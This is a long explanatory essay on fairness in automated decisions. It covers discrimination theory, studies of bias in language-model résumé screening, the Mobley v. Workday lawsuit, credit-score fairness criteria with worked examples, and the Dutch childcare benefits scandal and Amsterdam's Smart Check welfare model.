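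On this view, software that rewards a maths degree already acts on sex, and deleting the sex label doesn't change that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that acting on sex is not always wrong, and that deciding when it is requires a moral theory. For example, an insurer hiring actuaries needs people who know mathematics, and the view leaves open whether it wrongs anybody by rewarding a maths degree. But the view does undermine the defence that an employer can't have discriminated because it removed sex from the data.

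Kohler-Hausmann (2018), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, criticised attempts to detect racial discrimination by imagining a change in someone's race and nothing else. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that researchers can test for discrimination by changing the signals of race rather than race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan did this when they sent employers invented résumés under different names. They chose the names from birth records and surveyed people to find out which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately Black names, because respondents did not recognise them as such. Weinberger compares this with the art market. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see what authenticity adds to the price, but a dealer could list an original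 as a forgery and see what buyers offer. This test works even though authenticity is valuable only because of social conventions.

Weinberger concedes that the method needs a manageable list of signals. In 2017 academics staged part of a 2016 presidential debate with a man repeating Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeating Donald Trump's. Many people in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. People judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this doesn't prove that Clinton's sex had done her no harm. An experimenter who had to adjust every gesture to allow for such differences would have little left to hold constant.

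Swapping the name on a résumé tests only one signal of an applicant's sex or race. In Amazon's case, the signals were clubs, colleges and verbs. Software could ignore names and still give higher scores to applicants who write "executed", a verb more common on male engineers' résumés.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, offer a way to specify what such a test covers. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level facts, much as red is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson card, we can say that it pecked because the card was red or because it was crimson, and both explanations can be true. Likewise, race can cause a rejection through the facts that make it up. The auditor has to list those facts, and other people can then dispute the list. This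 makes it clear what the two sides disagree about, though it doesn't settle whether a maths degree or a college belongs on the list.

### Language models that rank applicants

Since 2024, researchers have repeated the name experiment on language models, programs that are trained on huge amounts of text and can read and compare applications. Their results conflict.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan put different names on more than 500 real résumés and compared them with job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three models that turn each text into a long list of numbers rather than answering questions. The résumés whose numbers were closest to those of the job description counted as selected. White-sounding names did significantly better in 85.1% of the statistical tests, and female names in 11.1%.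 These percentages count tests, not applicants, so they measure how consistent the bias was rather than how large.

Studies in which chatbots assess job applicants have tended to find an advantage for women. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Women scored higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, while Black men scored lower. The researchers estimate that these differences could change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. All 22 models chose the woman more often than the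 man, with an overall rate of 56.9%.

Some of this advantage for women comes from making the models choose between two candidates. When Rozado asked them to rate each CV separately, it became negligible. If the candidates are equally good and a model has to pick one, a preference too small to notice in a rating can determine the choice. Most of the models also tended to pick whichever candidate came first, so an audit that always listed the women first would have exaggerated their advantage.

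A strict cut-off also magnifies small differences. Suppose two groups' scores follow the same bell curve, except that one group's average is higher by a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A cut-off that passes the top half of the lower-scoring group passes 54% of the other group. One that passes the top 10% of the lower-scoring group passes about 12% of the other, and one that passes the top 1% passes 1.3%. Members of the higher-scoring group are therefore 8% more likely to pass the first cut-off and 30% more likely to pass the last.

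Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions not to discriminate worked in tests with little context, but failed once the tests included company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the best candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

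These findings are fairly secure because each comes from comparing the same models under different conditions. It is harder to explain why Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite. Their models measured how closely a résumé resembled a job description, and the results depended partly on the résumé's length and how common the name was. Chatbots get further training in how to respond to people, which may make them lean away from familiar prejudices. But the studies also used different models, names and jobs, and any of these could explain some of the difference.

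Karvonen and Marks also found that models could infer race from the colleges on a résumé, and that the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. They addressed this by finding the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to race and sex, and neutralising them. This kept the differences below 2.5% in every test. The method targets the inference itself, so it avoids the futile task of deleting revealing words one by one, but it can remove only the traits that somebody thought to look for.

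An audit can also miss bias by averaging across jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford University research that found a tool can pass an overall audit while systematically screening out Black applicants. For example, a tool might assess 100 Black and 100 white applicants for each of two jobs. It passes 70 Black and 50 white applicants for warehouse work, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for work as analysts. Both groups have 100 successes out of 200, so an audit of the combined results would miss the lower pass rate for Black applicants for analyst work.

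All the name experiments were simulations with general-purpose models, many of which their makers have since replaced. Much less is known about the products employers buy. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its product predicts job performance.

### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may reveal more about one such product, the recruitment software that Workday sells to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. HR Dive reports that he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's tools, and that all of them turned him down. The rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, so he inferred that no human had made them.

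According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed claims of disparate impact, which don't require intent. She found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of the rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained the software on biased data.

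A claim needs little evidence to be plausible. A rejection at midnight suggests that software sent it, but software that only rejects people without a required licence would send one at midnight too. The number of rejections is weak evidence unless we know how often applicants usually succeed. About one in 38,000 applicants would fail 100 times in a row if each had an independent 10% chance at every job, compared with about one in 21 if the chance were 3%.

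In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Sellers reports that employers used Workday's tools to reject about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

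Later rulings have let the main claims against Workday proceed, without deciding whether its software discriminates. In March 2026, Lin ruled that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. On 22 June she refused to dismiss claims under California law, although some of the plaintiffs live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a disability claim based on proxies, which alleges that such tools can screen out people whose records show medical leave or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday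 is liable as an employer in its own right, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that its technology assesses qualifications and ignores protected traits. The customers' role could matter a great deal if they set the criteria and review the results. Ignoring protected traits is a much weaker defense, because Amazon's models also worked from what applicants had written about their qualifications.

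Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. Those tests would be better evidence than either side's public statements. But in May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday need not give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data are privileged because the company's lawyers had curated them. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that scoring systems make discrimination easier to prove if the law opens their records to inspection, but the plaintiffs in this case have not been able to inspect the most useful records.

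### Rejected by everyone at once

Hellman and the philosopher Kathleen Creel ask whether good applicants would have a complaint if software such as Workday's rejected them for reasons unconnected with race, sex, age or disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their argument with a bank whose software learns to reject people called Jamila because several past borrowers with that name happened to default. If the name has no connection with race or any other protected trait, the rule is merely arbitrary, and Creel and Hellman don't think arbitrariness is a moral problem in itself. People often make arbitrary choices between applicants, and a Jamila refused by one bank can try another.

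Creel and Hellman judge the case differently if every bank uses the same software, because then an applicant it rejects by mistake can't borrow anywhere. The same may happen if the banks buy different products trained on the same records. For Creel and Hellman, the wrong is her exclusion from an important opportunity, not the mistake about her.

Hiring shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 100,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects a random 30% of them.

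| Software used by the ten employers | Chance that all ten reject a good applicant | People shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent programs | 0.3¹⁰ = 0.000006 | Fewer than 1 |
| Eight copies of one program and two independent ones | 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.027 | 2,700 |
| Ten copies of one program | 0.3 | 30,000 |

Every row has 300,000 wrongful rejections in total. With independent programs, nearly everyone is wrongly rejected a few times. With ten copies of one program, 30,000 people are wrongly rejected all ten times and the other 70,000 never are.

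Ten rejections can do far more than ten times the damage of one, because a person with no job offers has no income, while a person with seven offers instead of ten has lost very little. This weakens the objection that the result is only a different distribution of bad luck, since everybody starts with the same 30% risk at each employer. The objection is stronger when a program's judgments are accurate. Ten careful hospitals would all reject an applicant for a surgeon's job who had never studied medicine, and nobody would think another hospital should lower its standards to give her a chance.

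More accurate software would shrink the problem. Employers could also shrink it without lowering the error rate, by using different programs or choosing at random among borderline applicants. The usual fairness criteria wouldn't detect the problem, because the people shut out need not share a race or sex. Employers couldn't detect it from their own files either, because each would find that its software had wrongly rejected 30% of good applicants whether or not the other nine used the same program.

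## Credit scores: accurate predictions from an unjust past

Most people who are denied loans are turned down for something that does predict missed payments, unlike Jamila, whose name happened to match a pattern in old files. An American credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts, based on what they have borrowed and whether they paid it back. It does not use race. Yet Black Americans get lower scores on average, partly because earlier discrimination left them with less wealth and income. This makes credit the hardest case for the technical view of bias, because if the predictions are right, an engineer has nothing obvious to fix.

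### Why the scores differ

In 2003 the US Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study the effects of credit scoring, which led to the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). According to KDnuggets' *Patterns in credit payment histories* (2007), Federal Reserve staff examined three scoring models, including one they had built themselves. They concluded that the models were highly predictive and not biased against any demographic group, although Black and Hispanic Americans had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic whites. A trade press article, *Credit Scores not Proxies for Loan Discrimination, Says Fed Report* (2007), told lenders that the finding might ease their worries about relying on scores.

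"Not biased" here means only that the score is not a proxy for race. A missed payment predicts further missed payments among white borrowers too, so it would belong in the score even if every borrower were white. But this doesn't explain why one group misses more payments.

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that question. It links the credit records of more than 25 million Americans to census and tax data. By age 30, 73% of Black people have a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, compared with 36% of white people. The average gap in scores is about 100 points (Bogan, 2025, *Discussant Comments*). The two kinds of test from the COMPAS dispute give opposite results for these scores. Black borrowers fall behind more often than white borrowers with the same score, so the scores understate their risk. But Black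 borrowers also had lower scores to begin with than white borrowers who go on to repay equally well.

The Minneapolis Fed's *Why do some people pay loans on time?* reports that the gaps remain after the researchers control for income, and that trouble usually starts with something small, such as a phone or utility bill sent to a debt collector. Nathaniel Hendren, one of the researchers, thinks the differences originate in childhood. This complicates the explanation based on inherited poverty but doesn't refute it, because housing discrimination helped determine where Black children grew up.

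### Thin credit files

Part of the disparity comes from missing information. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson studied 50 million anonymised credit files and found that a widely used score predicts default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. Its AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy that Northpointe cited for COMPAS, was 7% to 9% lower for them. Blattner and Nelson estimated how rejected applicants would have handled a mortgage by checking whether those applicants kept up payments on other debts, such as car loans.

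A less precise score can cost a group loans even if it is right on average. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least an 85% chance of repaying. Of 100 applicants, 50 have a 95% chance and 50 have a 65% chance. If their files show which is which, the lender approves 50 of them. If the files are nearly empty, the lender knows only that such applicants repay 80% of the time, and refuses all 100, including 50 excellent borrowers. (With a cut-off of 75%, the same ignorance would get everyone approved, so it hurts groups whose average is below the bar.)

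Blattner and Nelson found that changing the model did little to close the gap in accuracy between groups, whether they trained a separate model for each group or gave minority applicants more weight in training. About half of the gap came from what the applicants' credit files contained, such as few past loans, a short history or earlier defaults. The files are thin partly because lenders refused these people before, and each refusal leaves the next lender with no new repayment history to judge them by.

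In their simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the disparity in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people it had been against lenders' interest to refuse. Better data could therefore reduce the disparity considerably. Records of on-time rent and phone payments might supply some of it, since these bills often reach a credit file only when someone fails to pay them. But the simulation held each group's true risk of default fixed, and a large disparity remained. When applicants are in fact more likely to default, more information about them only makes lenders more certain about refusing them.

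### Who gets a loan under each rule

A lender could accept the scores and change how it uses them. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro calculated what this would cost the lender, using 301,536 scores from 2003 that the Federal Reserve had collected for its report. They counted anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account as defaulting, and imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers do not default. They then looked for the most profitable way for that lender to follow each of five rules.

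| Rule | What is equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | Chance of repayment at the threshold | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | Score at the threshold | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who get loans | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | That share, and the share of defaulters who get loans | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants who get loans | 69.8% |

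Ignoring race and using a single threshold costs the lender almost nothing, but it makes loans much harder to get for Black people who would not default than for white people who would not default. Statistical parity reverses this gap. Equal opportunity removes it for less than a quarter of what parity costs. Equalized odds is expensive because the lender can't use its better information about white applicants. It must be as inaccurate for every group as it is for the one it predicts worst, and must approve some applicants by lottery. These comparisons don't estimate what a real bank would lose, because defaulting on some account is far more common than defaulting on a particular new loan (about 18% against 2% at the usual cut-off for good loans).

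A smaller example with invented numbers shows the effect on borrowers as well as on profit. A lender earns 1 unit on every loan that a customer repays and loses 4 on every default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. Of its 800 Blue applicants, 560 have a 90% chance of repaying, 160 have a 70% chance and 80 have a 20% chance. Of its 100 Green applicants, 20 have a 90% chance, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 20% chance.

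| | One threshold | Equal opportunity | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blues who get loans | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| Greens who get loans | 20 (20%) | 50 (50%) | 70 (70%) |
| Share of Blues who would repay who get loans | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of Greens who would repay who get loans | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Greens who default | 2 | 11 | 27 |
| Lender's profit | 290 | 275 | 215 |

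Under equal opportunity, the lender accepts the 30 Greens with a 70% chance of repaying and loses half a unit on each. Under parity, it also accepts the 20 Greens with a 20% chance and loses 3 units on each. It could instead reach parity by refusing 160 good Blue customers, but that would cost it 80 units, more than the 60 it loses on the riskiest Greens.

Hardt and colleagues recommend equal opportunity partly for the incentive it creates. Under a single threshold, a score's mistakes harm the people it predicts badly. Equal opportunity shifts the losses to the lender, which then has a reason to find better information. This is an advantage, but Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that one lender can do little alone about a file that is thin because every other lender refused the applicant credit.

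### Loans that make borrowers worse off

The 27 Greens who default cost the lender money, but they also end up with a default on their credit records. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how lending rules affect the people they are meant to help. In its model, repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is above two-thirds and lowers it for anyone below.

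Under these assumptions, the Greens' average score rises by 10.5 points with one threshold and by 12.75 with equal opportunity. With statistical parity it falls by 8.25, because the losses of the 20 riskiest borrowers outweigh everybody else's gains. A lender who only wants profit doesn't lower the average here, since it requires an 80% chance of repayment and borrowers benefit when their chance is 67% or higher.

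Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2003 scores. Parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when the ratio was ten to one. At the higher ratio, the bank lends less to everyone, so parity requires fewer risky loans. Equal opportunity did no harm in either case, but the researchers prove that it can in other populations, and that it can even result in fewer loans to a disadvantaged group than a profit-seeking bank would make.

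The result shows that more loans don't always help the group that gets them, but it is a weaker argument for leaving lenders alone. Liu and colleagues measure harm only by credit scores, so they leave out what borrowers did with the money, and they assume that a refusal changes nothing. They also show that extra lending is more likely to help if a bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, a mistake it could make when applicants have little credit history.

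The lender may gain in the long run too. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) builds on this model and considers applicants just below the break-even point. Those who repay a first loan come back as better customers, and the lender can refuse those who defaulted if they apply again. If repayment improves a borrower's prospects, a lender that gives some weight to fairness ends up with more profitable applicants than one that gives it none. But the comparison covers only the second round and leaves out what the lender lost on the first loans.

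### Is it fair to charge by risk?

A lender could accept the 30 Greens with a 70% chance of repaying, without losing money on them, by charging them more. It would break even if it earned about 1.7 units instead of 1 on each loan they repaid. Supporters of risk-based pricing count this access to credit in its favour, but they also think the higher price is fair in itself. Actuaries have long said the same of insurance, arguing that each customer should pay what he is expected to cost the insurer.

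The argument against a common price is that safer borrowers have to cover losses on riskier ones. Suppose the lender wants only to break even on the 50 Greens it accepts under equal opportunity. It must earn 0.44 units per repaid loan from the 20 safest and 1.71 from the other 30. At a common price of 1.13, the safest pay two and a half times what their own risk requires. They can fairly object that they did nothing to deserve that, and a rival that offers them a lower price will soon leave the first lender with only the riskier customers.

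Insurers made this argument in 2007, when the Federal Trade Commission studied credit-based scores for car insurance. According to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, the commission found that the scores probably made Black and Hispanic drivers pay relatively more. Marc Racicot, president of the American Insurance Association, replied in a statement that the commission's findings closely agreed with the Federal Reserve's (ProgramBusiness, 2007, *Report Reiterates Correlation Between Credit Scoring and Risk*).

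A correlation between credit and risk shows that insurers aren't charging more out of prejudice. To show that their prices are fair, they also have to assume that people should bear the cost of their own risk, and nobody accepts that in every situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's discussion of cases in which fairness means treating unequal risks alike. At an airport, everyone puts their bags through the scanner, though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying anything dangerous. The assumption is most convincing when people choose their risks, as speeding drivers do, and less so for a 22-year-old who has poor credit because their parents couldn't help with an unpaid phone bill. For loans, higher interest also makes repayment harder, so it can help cause the default it is meant to cover.

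### Judging a person by other people's records

A borrower's "own risk" is an estimate based on the records of similar people. A 70% chance of repaying means that 70% of them repaid. Someone who would certainly have repaid is still treated as a risk because the other 30% did not, and she may object that the lender should have judged her as an individual.

Taken literally, the demand is impossible to meet, because any prediction about the applicant requires generalising from other people. A loan officer who interviews her and notices that she is punctual and well prepared is relying on how punctual, well-prepared people have behaved before. Even her own payment history predicts her next payment only because people with good histories usually keep paying.

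Philosophers therefore look for a narrower demand. One proposal is to use finer groups. For example, a lender who knows only an applicant's neighbourhood should also look at her payments. Benjamin Eidelson, a legal philosopher, permits generalisations even about race or sex if the decision-maker also pays attention to how a person's own choices set her apart. A score built from her payments reflects those choices better than one built from her postcode, but it works badly for someone with a thin file, who has had little chance to make choices that a lender can see. Schauer and the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen point out, however, that equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences and treating everyone the same.

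A lender may have duties to applicants even when its generalisations are sound. If it can cheaply get better evidence about a person, it has little excuse for relying on a cruder average. It should also let applicants see and correct their files. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people also need to know how such decisions work so that they can plan around them and challenge mistakes. None of this would help an applicant whose file is complete and correct but who is poor because others wronged her family.

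### Carrying an injustice forward

Hardt and colleagues show why no comparison of error rates can identify that applicant's complaint. In one of their scenarios, a score uses something like the language people speak at home, which predicts default only through its link to race. In the other, it uses wealth, which directly affects whether people can repay. They choose the numbers so that race, scores and defaults follow exactly the same pattern in both scenarios. Any moral difference between the two must therefore lie in how the pattern arose.

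Hellman's argument about compounding injustice starts there. For a lender it runs roughly as follows.

1. Past discrimination wrongly left many Black Americans with less wealth and income.
2. Having less wealth and income makes people more likely to miss payments, which lowers their credit scores.
3. A lender who refuses them because of their scores therefore harms them on the basis of a disadvantage that injustice gave them, and extends the injustice to a new part of their lives.
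4. Anyone dealing with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to carry it forward.
5. So the lender has a moral reason not to refuse them, which other reasons may outweigh.

The fourth premise applies even to a lender founded last year that has discriminated against nobody, because it concerns what the lender does now, and someone can wrongly make an injury worse without having caused it. The lender could more persuasively object to being the one who pays. If the whole country is responsible for putting the injustice right, it is odd to make whichever firm the victim happens to ask for a loan pay for it.

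When the lender gives up 15 units of profit to satisfy equal opportunity, it may also pass that cost on by charging other borrowers more, including people who are as poor as the Greens and had no part in the injustice. Under parity, Greens who default bear some of the cost. These objections don't refute Hellman's conclusion, because she claims only that the lender has a reason, not that it always outweighs others. But they do suggest that public loan guarantees might be a better remedy than a private lender's generosity, much as Hedden would help poor drivers by cutting their taxes.

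The argument is also hard to apply to individuals. A Black applicant and a white applicant may have the same score and have grown up equally poor, and nobody can say how much of either's poverty comes from injustice. Eidelson avoids this problem by focusing on consequences. He thinks banks should care whether their tools keep some racial groups poorer than others, because that pattern does harm however it arose.

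### Would the evidence work in a just world?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman misses a distinction. They compare two systems that direct police patrols. A forecasting system sends patrols to neighbourhoods where police have recorded many crimes. A camera system uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it scans nearby footage and sends officers to the scene. If segregation and neglect have concentrated crime in Black neighbourhoods, both systems will send more officers there, and innocent residents will face more stops. Both compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet the forecasts seem less fair than the cameras. Loi and colleagues think the forecasts would still seem less fair if the police equalised the false positive rates by holding forecasts to a stricter standard.

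Their explanation is a counterfactual test, which involves identifying what makes a piece of evidence informative and considering whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Footage of a robbery would show where the robbery happened in any society, but without segregation and neglect, old crime records would be much less useful for predicting where the next crime will happen. Some forecasting passes the test. Thieves would work in busy railway stations in a just world too, so police may use past thefts to decide which stations to patrol. Using evidence that fails the test to impose a burden requires more caution.

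Loi and colleagues think postcodes would probably stop predicting who repays if housing had never been segregated, so a score that uses them fails their test. A record of missed payments seems more likely to pass, since some people would be careless or unlucky with money in any society. Income is harder to classify, and two of their medical examples support different answers. If diabetes makes a drug less effective, diabetes passes as a predictor even when injustice caused it, because the drug would work no better on a diabetic patient in a just world. If low income predicts that treatment will fail because patients can't get to their appointments, income fails the test, because a fairer society would get them there. Income in a credit score resembles both examples, because a small income leaves less money for debts in any society, but in a fairer one fewer people would be so poor that a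 broken car meant a missed payment.

Much of an ordinary credit score may therefore pass the test. A lender who used only the parts that pass would still refuse Black applicants more often, because past injustice has left fewer of them with good payment records. The test explains what is wrong with using a postcode, but not what troubles people about the rest of the score. Hellman's argument explains that too, but anyone who accepts it must also object to the cameras.

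The test has a more practical use when the decision is whom to help. Loi and colleagues argue that if evidence predicts a bad outcome only because of injustice, that is a further reason to use it to direct support. A bank could use low scores to identify people to offer debt advice, or it could offer a small first loan to someone with an almost empty credit file and a fair chance of repaying it. Each repayment would add to the record that the next lender sees.

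## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands: false accusations and an attempt at a fair model

A welfare office that relies on a bad score can take back money that a family has already spent, which is a different harm from being refused a loan. The Dutch tax authority took back such money from tens of thousands of parents, some of whom it had picked out with a risk score. Amsterdam later tried to build a score for its own welfare applicants that would avoid the known mistakes.

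### The childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. It pays in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards. The government tightened its fraud checks from 2011, and in 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the model worked, drawing on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

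The model's builders compared past applications that officials had judged correct with others they had judged incorrect, and used several dozen risk factors. An application received points for each factor it met, and the total was its risk score. The model adjusted itself as new results came in. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review and suspended those families' payments. The official saw the score but not the reasons for it.

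One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher scores. The government told Amnesty International that this did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept even if the model didn't distinguish one foreign nationality from another. Officials also used nationality outside the model when they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after suspecting 120 to 150 Ghanaians of fraud.

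An official could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If parents had left a signature off the childcare contract, or paid their own share of the fees late, the authority could reclaim everything it had paid them, which easily came to tens of thousands of euros. When parents asked what they had done wrong, they often got no answer. If a parent with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Some families went bankrupt or lost their homes.

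In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice", and in January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned. The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The authority called the tax authority's processing of applicants' dual nationality "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). A further fine of €3.7 million followed in 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

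### The model's share of the harm

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" part of the scandal. If the tax authority had used a lottery instead, foreign citizens would not have been more likely than Dutch citizens to be selected, so the model caused that wrong. But a selected family would still have lost just as much over a missing signature.

The repayment rule also exposed poorerParents to larger debts, because the state had reimbursed more of their childcare costs. It paid up to 96% for parents on low incomes and 33.3% for parents on high incomes. On a childcare bill of €12,000, a poor family could receive €11,520 and a rich one about €4,000. If both forgot the same signature and had to repay everything, the poor family would owe nearly three times as much.

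Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued that the law did not require the tax authority to apply the rule so harshly. He said it was out of all proportion to make someone repay €10,000 because they couldn't justify a claim for €10, and that the Raad van State, the highest administrative court, failed parents by approving such demands (DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)). The court later changed course and required repayments to be proportionate.

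The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often several of the tax authority's practices affected people of foreign and Dutch descent. Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios. If a share p of a group is selected, the group's odds of selection are p / (1 − p). The odds ratio is the odds for people of foreign descent divided by the odds for people of Dutch descent.

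| Practice | Odds ratio, 2014 | Odds ratio, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the risk model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Investigation by CAF, an anti-fraud team | 16.10 | Ended |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

The ratio of 8.39 compares odds, so it is larger than the ratio between the two groups' selection rates. If the model had selected 10% of people of Dutch descent, for example, it would have selected 48% of people of foreign descent, just under five times the rate.

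By this measure, the anti-fraud team's investigations were even more lopsided than the model's selections. But we can't divide the blame precisely from these figures. A family could get the label of intent only after somebody had checked its file, so the third row partly reflects whom the authority had chosen to check. The first row doesn't isolate the effect of the citizenship question either. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, who got no points for that factor, so other factors probably contributed. Deleting the question might have left much of the gap in place, as deleting the word "women's" might have at Amazon.

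### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. A caseworker there reads each application for welfare benefits and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists who received the model and its test results from the city. The city wanted Smart Check to help it investigate fewer people and find more errors. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection.

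The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns how each feature affects the risk and adds the effects together, so staff can see how much each feature contributed to a score. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

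Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical audit by one of the news organisations involved, covers results by sex, age, Dutch citizenship, Western or non-Western nationality, and parenthood. The city wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally, so it chose to equalise what it called the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. These are the first model's results for citizenship.

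| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against foreigners and the last suggests bias against Dutch citizens, much as with COMPAS. The city's measure also differs from the false positive rate in a way that matters to applicants. If p is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then

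false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p).

The table implies that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. The groups would have borne equal burdens, but a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have been more likely to be wrongly flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position.

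The gap was wider for nationality, with people of a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

### Reweighting and the live pilot

To remove the bias, the city reweighted the past cases before retraining the model. Suppose the files contain 100 people with Western nationalities, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 with non-Western nationalities, of whom 60 did. An engineer can count each of those 40 as 1.25 people and each of those 60 as 0.83 of a person. Among people who did not deserve investigation, each Western person counts as 0.83 and each non-Western person as 1.25. Each group then has a weighted total of 50 who deserved investigation and 50 who did not. A feature that predicts the outcome only by revealing nationality no longer improves the model's predictions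 on the weighted cases. The method requires people's nationality during training but not when the model scores a new applicant.

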